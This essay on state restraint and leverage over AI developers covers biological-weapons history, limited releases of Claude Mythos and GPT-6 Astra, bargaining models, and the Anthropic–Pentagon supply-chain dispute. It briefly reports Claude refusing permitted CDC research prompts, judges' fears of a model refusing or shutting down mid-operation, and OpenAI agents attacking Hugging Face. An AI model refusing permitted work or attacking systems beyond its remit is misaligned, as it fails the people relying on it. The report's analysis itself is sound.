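*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes several motives. Germs were awkward weapons for an army because they took days to make anyone ill, the wind could carry them to the wrong place, and commanders could not predict how far a disease would spread. The United States could already deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons. Nixon also had a political reason to act, because the public was angry about chemical weapons,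 partly over an accident that killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968.

The other main worry was that poorer states would copy the American programme. The United States had spent a lot of money learning how to turn germs into weapons, but anyone who learned from its results could do it cheaply. It had a huge lead in expensive weapons, so it had little reason to develop a cheap one that might cancel that lead. The worry was more serious because American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could work over very large areas.

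The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but had no provision for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which did weapons work under the cover of civilian medicine, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of Biopreparat's senior scientists, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. They assumed the Americans were hiding a programme, and the convention gave them no way to check.

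In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to give up biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led the investigation that disproved it. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

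American restraint survived Soviet cheating because Washington had decided that it was better off without biological weapons whatever Moscow did. Moscow wanted the weapons and ran little risk of getting caught. Inspection therefore matters most when at least one side still wants the weapon, which is very likely to be true of AI. A state that gave up an AI it badly wanted would need to know that its rivals had done the same.

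Inspection would also have been difficult. The tanks and laboratories that make vaccines can also make weapons, much as AI that repairs a network can attack one. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would expose commercial secrets and American defences without catching cheats. Vaynman and Volpe object to inspecting AI for almost the same reasons.

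### Mythos and Astra: held back from whom?

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a vetted group so its members could fix software flaws before attackers found them. The group included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic described the limit as temporary and hoped eventually to release models of similar ability to everyone, with better safeguards.

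The UK's AI Security Institute reported its tests of the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). One test was a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could have broken into a well-protected company.

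The limited release continued for months, but its users grew to include the American and European cybersecurity agencies. Other developers were catching up, so Anthropic's restraint could delay the spread of these abilities but not prevent it.

On 1 September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety rules. The company explained its preparations in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), published after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and it had paused some of its training. OpenAI released the model anyway, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. OpenAI plans to give more organisations access and to loosen the limits for them.

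OpenAI held back some of a model's functions, while Anthropic initially held back a whole model. OpenAI's method lets it keep selling the model for ordinary work, so it loses less revenue. But the model still has the dangerous ability, which stays out of use only as long as the filters work and the company keeps them.

Neither company was withholding its AI from governments. Keeping a model from the public can even increase its value as a weapon. If only a few companies and agencies can use Mythos, a government with access has an advantage over everyone without it, which it would lose if Anthropic released the model publicly. The repairs reduce that value, because no government can use a flaw that Microsoft or Apple has fixed. So we can infer very little from a limited release about whether a state is withholding an AI from use as a weapon.

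### Commercial AI in military operations

The US military was already using less restricted models in its operations. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that it had used Claude, through the data company Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The report did not establish exactly what the model did.

The evidence is more detailed for the American strikes on Iran that began on 28 February. The *Journal* reported that US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, hours after President Trump, in a contract dispute, had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *The Washington Post* reported in March that Maven, a Pentagon targeting system that included Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

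If these reports are right, the United States weaponised a commercial AI in the sense used here, because the AI directly helped an attack, even if officers approved each strike. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapons, says reports have linked military AI to serious harm to civilians in American operations in Iran and Israeli ones in Gaza, but this doesn't show that the AI caused the harm. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information often doesn't reveal how far people were involved in a particular attack.

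The armed forces used general-purpose models for office work and analysis before they used them to find targets, and the public learned of the change from newspapers afterwards. No single event marked the shift in the way that the first use of an atomic bomb marked the start of nuclear warfare. By March 2026, it was probably already too late to build a taboo against using AI in war at all.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

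Governments are still discussing a narrower limit, on weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. After three years of work, a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but left open whether the rules should be legally binding.

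The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without settling that question. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries gave the experts two more years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible.

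About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A proposal from Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start treaty negotiations also failed. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week.

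The effort to restrict autonomous weapons might still succeed even if powerful states oppose it. The nuclear taboo grew despite American resistance, and in October 163 states at the UN General Assembly backed a call to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. Supporters could also write their own treaty outside the convention, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. But the nuclear taboo grew over decades in which nobody used the weapons. Stop Killer Robots says that armed forces are already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine, so a ban would have to take away weapons that soldiers now rely on.

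Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out much of what a powerful AI can do in a war. Maven's target lists could remain legal if an officer approved each attack, and an AI that finds flaws in railway software might not count as an autonomous weapon.

### Which restraint lasted

American restraint lasted longest where the country could do without the weapon. In 1991 the United States could do without nuclear weapons against Iraq because its conventional bombs could destroy Iraqi tanks. In 1969 it could give up biological weapons because its nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack. In both cases it also had reason to fear that other countries would copy it if it used the weapon, which would have made its own cities less safe. The Soviet Union still wanted biological weapons and expected nobody to check, so it secretly continued its program after signing the 1972 treaty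 banning them.

Clear limits also helped restraint last. Nixon gave up all biological weapons instead of promising to use only the milder ones, and the nuclear taboo makes no exception for small warheads. Nobody has set such a limit for AI. Commanders find it useful in almost every part of their work, and it is hard for outsiders to tell when they go from using it to summarise reports to using it to rank targets.

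A promise to keep AI out of war altogether would therefore have little in common with the restraint that lasted, but a promise never to use AI to attack hospitals or the systems that control nuclear weapons would have more. A state gains little by attacking a rival's hospitals and has good reason to fear that others would copy the attack. The damage would be obvious even if the attacker tried to hide, though the victim might struggle to prove who was responsible.

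## How does control of an AI give a state power over its builders?

A state's control of an AI gives it leverage over the builders because they have a great deal to lose.

### Why builders are open to pressure

AI companies commit their money long before they know whether a government will let them earn it back. Anthropic has reportedly promised at least $518 billion for computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. The company would owe an average of about $41 billion a year even with nothing to sell. It could rent out some of the computers, but it can't recover the years its staff spent on one system. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) points out that leading models lose value within months, so even a six-month delay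 in releasing a model could wipe out much of what it would have earned.

The companies also need government support to get chips, electricity, building permits and access to foreign markets, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* A company that wants to sell shares is even more exposed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, lists the risk that the government could turn off Anthropic's models among the obstacles to its share offering.

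Many builders care what others do with their work. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release their most powerful internal models. Such people might resign if the state misused a system, but the state can keep them from leaving by hinting that someone less careful would replace them.

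### The state's means of pressure

The legal column of the table describes the United States, where the limits are clearest.

| Means | What the builder could lose | Lawful in the United States? | Used on AI builders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase or exclusion | Contracts, and sometimes its own suppliers | Choosing another supplier is; blacklisting an American company is disputed | Yes |
| Licensing and export rules | Permission to sell or release | Export controls are, within limits; no general licence exists | Yes, export controls |
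| Compulsory orders | The right to refuse work | Jumping the queue is; forced retraining is doubtful | Reporting duties yes; otherwise only threats |
| Custody of the weights | A say in later uses | Probably only with a new law and compensation | No public case of seizure |
| Limits on staff | Access to secrets, travel, a new job | Security clearances are; a general exit ban would not be | Yes, travel bans in China |
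| Threats to expose or release the system | Reputation, or most of its income | Publishing a test result may be; leaking trade secrets is not | No public case |

Two American laws let the government exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk", and *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how they differ. One gives the company 30 days' notice, a chance to reply and review by a court. The other lets the Pentagon act alone and without notice, and the Pentagon can try to keep the courts out by limiting what it discloses. The only publicly reported use before 2026 was against Acronis, a Swiss firm with reported Russian ties. In March 2026 Anthropic became the first American company to get the label, according to Quartz.

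A builder has more to fear from losing its suppliers than from losing the government as a customer. Amazon and Google, which are large Pentagon contractors, also supply the computers that Anthropic runs on. If the government could make its contractors drop a builder altogether, the builder would have no computers to serve its other customers. Endrias and Rozenshtein argue that the law doesn't give the government this power, and that Congress had to pass a separate act when it wanted similar restrictions on Huawei.

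The American export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls them the first known use of their kind. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work beside government testers, and significant computing power. A government may not even need to issue an order, and an informal request gives a company very little to challenge in court. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

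The US government's legal power to compel an AI company is less clear. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers in the act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. The government routinely uses the first to have its orders for existing products filled before other customers' orders. The second, which is largely untested, lets it make a company accept new work. If the Pentagon demanded an existing model without the contract terms that forbid certain uses, Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording would arguably favour the government. Ordering the company to retrain the model so that it stops refusing those uses looks much more like demanding a new product. It also raises an unsettled question about free speech, because the company would have to build in values it rejects.

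The government doesn't have to win that argument, because a company that could face criminal penalties for disobeying an order may settle before any judge rules. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened Anthropic with both compulsion and exclusion at one meeting in February 2026. The threats imply contradictory claims about the technology, that it is indispensable and that it is dangerous, but they reinforce each other as bargaining moves because each gives the company more to lose by refusing.

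China relies more on restricting the movement of staff. In March 2026 it stopped two founders of the start-up Manus from leaving the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes travel restrictions at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and a rule from July that limits sending technical staff abroad.

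Seizing the weights would be more drastic. When President Truman took over steel mills in 1952 to avert a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress, and a president who seized a model would probably meet the same objection. A state that already had a copy could threaten to publish it, which would let customers run the model without paying the builder. But publishing it would also give the model to the state's rivals, so the builder has little reason to believe the threat. The builder would more readily believe a threat to publish an embarrassing safety test.

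### What refusal costs

Suppose a state and a builder can together produce something worth 100. If talks fail, the builder can sell elsewhere for 40, and the state can use an older system worth 20. These fallbacks are their outside options. Cooperation adds 100 − 40 − 20 = 40. If they split that gain equally, the builder gets 40 + 20 = 60 and the state gets 20 + 20 = 40.

The state can improve its share without making the AI any better.

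| Situation | Builder's option | State's option | Builder gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| The state closes the builder's other markets | 10 | 20 | 45 | 55 |
| The state also finds another supplier | 10 | 50 | 30 | 70 |

If the builder's outside option is worth *b* and the state's is worth *s*, the builder gets (100 + *b* − *s*)/2. Each unit the state takes off *b* or adds to *s* moves half a unit from the builder to the state. Closing the builder's markets gains the state 15 units, so it isn't worth doing if the state would lose more than that through lawsuits and angry allies. A believable threat to close them may gain the state as much with smaller losses.

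Now suppose the system cost 50 to build. A builder that gets 60 makes a profit of 10, while one that gets 30 loses 20. It still accepts the 30, because it has already spent the 50 and would get only 10 by refusing. But a builder that had foreseen this would not have built the system.

This is the hold-up problem, which the economists Oliver Williamson and, later, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart made central to the theory of the firm. *The holdup game* (2020) describes it as underinvestment by people who don't expect to capture the full return. The state loses too, because if nobody builds the system, it has only its old one, worth 20, instead of the 40 it could have had from a fair deal. It would like to promise restraint beforehand, but this is another commitment problem, because it will gain by breaking the promise once the builder has spent the money.

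The risk that the state will squeeze a builder can be enough to put it off. If the builder sees a chance *h* of ending up with 30 instead of 60, it expects 60 − 30*h*, which covers its costs of 50 only when *h* is at most a third.

Grossman and Hart's work helps explain why custody of a model's weights matters. No contract can cover everything that might happen, and they treat ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out. An AI contract can name forbidden uses, but the parties can't list everything the model will turn out to be good for. Whoever holds the weights is in the best position to decide on the uses the contract doesn't cover.

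The builder can also have leverage over the state. *The holdup game* quotes the economist Victor Goldberg, who describes a firm that can choose among several suppliers until it commits to one, which can then exploit it. An armed force that has built its planning around one company's model is in this position, so it has good reason to keep a second supplier, even one with a worse model.

### What power the builders keep

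A state that takes the weights gets a working model but not most of what its builders know, such as which training methods failed, which data caused trouble and how the model misbehaves. A copy that nobody can improve also loses its advantage quickly. If rivals' progress halves that advantage every six months, about 6% is left after two years. The state therefore usually wants updates, and it needs the company to make them.

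The restrictions that builders train into a model give them limited power over a state. While the model runs on the builders' machines, they can enforce its limits and watch for attempts to get around them. Once the state has the weights, it can train most of the refusals away, so the builders' own refusal to help would slow the state down more than the model's refusals would.

Other customers, particularly those abroad, give the builder a better alternative to a deal with the state. Moving abroad is harder, because the chips, the data centres and much of the staff would have to move too, and export rules can prevent some of that.

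Courts can protect a builder even where a law seems to bar them from hearing its case. According to Endrias and Rozenshtein, a company can argue that officials exceeded the law, that they violated the constitution, or that they publicly announced the reasons they now say must stay secret. In 2021 American judges temporarily blocked the Pentagon's listing of two Chinese companies, Xiaomi and Luokung, as military companies, because the Pentagon had given too little justification. A court can sometimes issue a temporary order within days, but a full case takes much longer, and customers may leave in the meantime.

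Builders are much stronger when they hold out together. Rozenshtein reports that other leading companies had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, which left Anthropic isolated. In the bargaining example, a willing competitor raises the state's option from 20 to 50. If every supplier insisted on the same limits, the state would have nobody to switch to. A formal pact between competitors might break antitrust law, though, so a joint refusal is more likely to come from their staff.

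Staff can refuse to do the work, resign or make their case in public. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Maven, then a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze images. Google responded by deciding not to renew its contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. Resignations hurt the state only if the people leaving are hard to replace.

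### When AI can do the builders' work

AI that automates AI research could make its builders much easier to replace. A state with the weights and enough computers could have the model design its own successor. In the example, suppose this raises the state's outside option to 60 and the builder's stays at 40. The two options add up to 100, so cooperation adds nothing and the builder has no bargaining power left.

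The Cairo Review suggests that models capable of improving themselves without human help may be less than a year away, but expects no single moment when their arrival is obvious to everyone. One test would be to give a separate team the weights, the computers and the AI, but no help from the original staff. If that team could repeatedly produce successors as good as the builder's own, the state would need the builder much less. This would be a better test than measuring how much code the AI writes, because people may still choose the research questions and catch the mistakes.

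Some evidence could come without an experiment. If a leading laboratory lost many of its senior researchers and its progress didn't slow, that would suggest that the AI was doing most of the research. Schneier and Sanders complain about the "outlandish" salaries of the best-paid AI researchers, which companies presumably pay because they still can't do without them. Even if AI did all the research, the state would still depend on whoever supplies the chips.

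### Oppenheimer and the Soviet prison laboratories

Governments have put pressure on indispensable scientists before. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1949 he and his fellow advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which President Truman ordered anyway. In 1954 the commission held a hearing on his past left-wing associations, his truthfulness and his advice on the bomb. It voted 4–1 to withdraw his security clearance, one day before the clearance would have expired.

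The government silenced Oppenheimer, an influential critic, inside its secret councils and showed other advisers what might happen if they opposed it. It lost little technical ability, because the United States had tested a hydrogen device in 1952 and many other physicists now understood the work. Its main loss was scientists' trust. Nearly 500 scientists at Los Alamos protested, and many physicists shunned Edward Teller, who had testified against Oppenheimer. In 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision against Oppenheimer because the process had been unfair.

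From about 1930, and on a larger scale from 1938, the Soviet secret police ran design offices staffed by imprisoned engineers. Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, developed the Tu-2 bomber as a prisoner. Vladimir Petlyakov's prison team designed the Pe-2, which became one of the most widely built Soviet bombers of the Second World War. These engineers couldn't resign, and their alternative was often a labour camp.

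Arresting engineers also wasted or destroyed a great deal of talent. The Soviet police shot the rocket engineer Georgy Langemak in 1938. Sergei Korolev nearly died in a gold-mining camp before he joined Tupolev's prison bureau. His team launched Sputnik in 1957, 13 years after his release. The prison offices produced good aircraft, but Tupolev had designed good aircraft before his arrest, so their success doesn't show that prison made anyone more productive.

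Oppenheimer's case is closer to what an American AI company faces. He could go on running his research institute at Princeton, much as a company excluded only from government contracts can go on selling to the public. Forced labour might also work badly for AI, because a resentful researcher could hide a good idea or a flaw in a model for years without anyone noticing, whereas officials could see whether a bomber flew.

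### Why a state might press builders instead of attacking a rival

Pressing a company is easier and less risky for a state than attacking a rival. A letter from a ministry may be enough, and it doesn't expose the secret software flaws that an attack would exploit. The company can't retaliate militarily, and foreign governments rarely retaliate over how a state treats its own firms. Pressure is also easier to reverse, because an official can lift an order within weeks but can't undo a blackout caused by an attack.

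Pressure can also give the state a claim on systems that don't exist yet, which no single attack can do. A state that makes a company promise early access gets to see the next model before its rivals do, and perhaps the one after that, whereas an attack on a rival's trains stops them for a day.

The drawbacks appear later and are easier to ignore. Hold-up discourages investment, and researchers who distrust the government may leave or refuse secret work. Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) warned that the Pentagon's threats could undermine its efforts to adopt AI. The Cairo Review argues that each American intervention makes Chinese open models more attractive to foreign customers, because Washington can't turn them off.

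China has a similar problem, though its government faces fewer legal obstacles. The Cairo Review points out that Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington but can't order a laboratory to stay at the frontier, which takes elite engineers and some freedom to experiment. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that the travel restrictions complicate the international collaboration that has long benefited Chinese researchers.

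Officials can also use this leverage for purposes unrelated to security. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An official with similar power over an AI company could press it to change what its model tells voters.

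### Who should decide on military use?

Some argue that elected governments should decide how armed forces use AI. In a post quoted by Republic World (2026), President Trump said military decisions belong to "your Commander-in-Chief". Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Armed forces also worry that commanders can't rely on a product if its supplier can restrict uses on its own authority during an operation, a practical concern that Endrias and Rozenshtein accept as real.

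The opposing view is that private refusal is a legitimate check on the state. The Center for American Progress says the dispute is about whether an American company can set terms for its own products. Refusal matters most when the work is secret, because voters can't punish a misuse they never hear of. The people asked to build the system may be the only outsiders who know about it. Their refusal is like that of soldiers whose reluctance to take part can stop a coup.

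A company that declines a contract hardly dictates military policy, because the government can still buy elsewhere or build its own system. But if it cuts off a system that troops are relying on in battle, it is dictating policy, and the case for refusal is much weaker unless the order is plainly illegal. Refusal is also harder to defend when the company has no competitors, because it is then close to a veto.

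Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the rules for military AI, so that neither the Pentagon nor a company decides alone. Legislation would answer the democratic objection better than an order from one official. An engineer might still refuse to do something Congress permits because they find it wrong, but they would then be refusing a public decision instead of filling a gap in the law.

Ya Libnan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies could afford to comply and start-ups couldn't. An official who can block a release for safety reasons could also block one to punish a company for refusing military work. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would make that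 abuse harder.

### Should the state own AI development?

The most direct way for a state to end these disputes is to own the builders. Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that oligarchs shouldn't control one. Schneier and Sanders propose more narrowly that, if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the market, the United States should turn their research into national laboratories overseen by Congress and run their computing like a public utility. They expect public ownership to make the models more transparent and to replace duplicate training runs with cooperation. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

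R Street argues against government ownership of AI companies, saying officials would choose which companies to favor, protect the ones they owned and pressure them to change their models' output. OODA Loop cites the Atomic Energy Commission, which withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance, as a warning about innovation under government ownership. Public ownership would also give the state control of both the army and the most powerful models, so citizens would lose whatever protection they get from a company that can refuse government demands.

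Staffing may be the hardest practical problem. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) proposes a public alternative to the private laboratories. Lockwood, in *The national security case for public AI*, replies that the proposal counts on affordable, mission-driven staff who don't exist in this field. Schneier and Sanders would match pay to the civil service and let anyone dissatisfied go elsewhere. A state that buys a company gets its computers and model weights, but the researchers can still leave. Nationalisation would therefore work best after a market collapse, when researchers had few better offers, or once AI could do their jobs.

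Governments can also take a stake in an AI company. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalisation usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts and export controls. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump said "I might" when TIME asked him about such investments, and that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%. Trump's model is the Intel deal, in which the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the shares and got no board seat.

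A stake like that would give taxpayers part of the profits but little formal say over the technology. A "golden share" would give a government a veto even if it owns almost none of the company. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals for golden shares that governments could use only when public safety is threatened. That limit would protect builders only if someone other than the government decided what counts as a threat.

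## How have the United States and China used power over AI developers?

In early 2026 the US government put several of these kinds of pressure on Anthropic to get more military use out of its AI, which is the opposite of withholding it. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for anything legal, while Anthropic wanted to keep two uses off limits. The dispute is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued, and the 59-page ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), quotes both sides' emails, letters and memoranda.

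### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, so Anthropic had already accepted that the Pentagon would weaponise its model. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

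In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then exchanged draft contract language for three months with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department and now uses the title Secretary of War, issued an AI strategy memorandum. It required an "any lawful use" provision in all the department's contracts to buy AI services. After that, a concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to his own written policy.

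Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government doesn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He didn't carry out this second threat, so the courts never had to decide whether the act allows this.

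Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Shortly afterwards, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", a broader ban than the law he later cited provides for.

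The paperwork followed, starting with Michael's four-page memorandum setting out the risk, dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation under two laws on 3 March, and Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here".

### What each side argued

The Pentagon argued that no supplier should be able to veto lawful operations, and that commanders must be able to rely on their tools. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. In a memorandum, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation.

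Anthropic replied that it was asking for very little. It told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that Congress wrote the existing laws before AI changed what a government could do with information about Americans. A rule that was harmless when analysts read files one at a time might permit something very different once a machine can read all of them. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company told the appeals court that Hegseth "did not uncover a plot to sabotage military systems", according to MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026).

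The fear of a remote shutdown turned out to be groundless, and the government eventually dropped that claim. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The concern that Claude might refuse a task is better founded, because a model that has learned to decline certain requests will do so without anyone intervening. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its researchers' prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem, but a military crew under fire could not wait days for a repair.

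The government has also described the limits differently at different times. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In the court record, only two limits were still in dispute by the end of the talks. Michael may have had the older terms in mind, since the two sides never signed the replacement contract.

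### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and published parts of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It says the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A few days later, after public criticism, the two sides added that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

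If the Pentagon rewrote its policy to let a drone choose its own targets, Anthropic's limit would still forbid using Claude for this. OpenAI's limit is tied to what law and policy require, so a looser policy might loosen the contract too. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later change wouldn't weaken it. That reading favours OpenAI, and a court would have to settle it if the Pentagon disagreed.

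OpenAI kept more practical control, though, because its models run only in the cloud, with safety filters that the company operates and security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. Anthropic's two limits existed only in its contract, since it could neither see nor block what the Pentagon did with Claude. OpenAI was therefore better placed to notice a breach, even though Anthropic's wording was stricter. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just replaced his company, but the wording of OpenAI's contract gives his complaint some support.

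### Two laws, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Hegseth had used two laws. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 out of concern that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code in sensitive military systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, dates from 2018, and challenges to its use go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
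|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No, by two judges to one |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She read the 2010 law as aimed at covert sabotage, which doesn't describe a company openly arguing over contract terms. The law also requires the secretary to explain to Congress which milder measures he considered and why they were inadequate. In his letters to Congress, Hegseth said only that none were available. An obvious milder measure was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with that.

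Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly, which the First Amendment forbids. The government argued that it would have done the same even if Anthropic had kept quiet about its refusal. Lin rejected this because the two limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon had cleared and praised the company. Nobody in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the press had reported the dispute. The government announced the penalties the day after Amodei's public statement, in posts that attacked the company's "arrogance" and "virtue-signaling". Lin also found the threat to use the Defense Production Act inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage.

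The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

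Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but said the definition in the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design a future model to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

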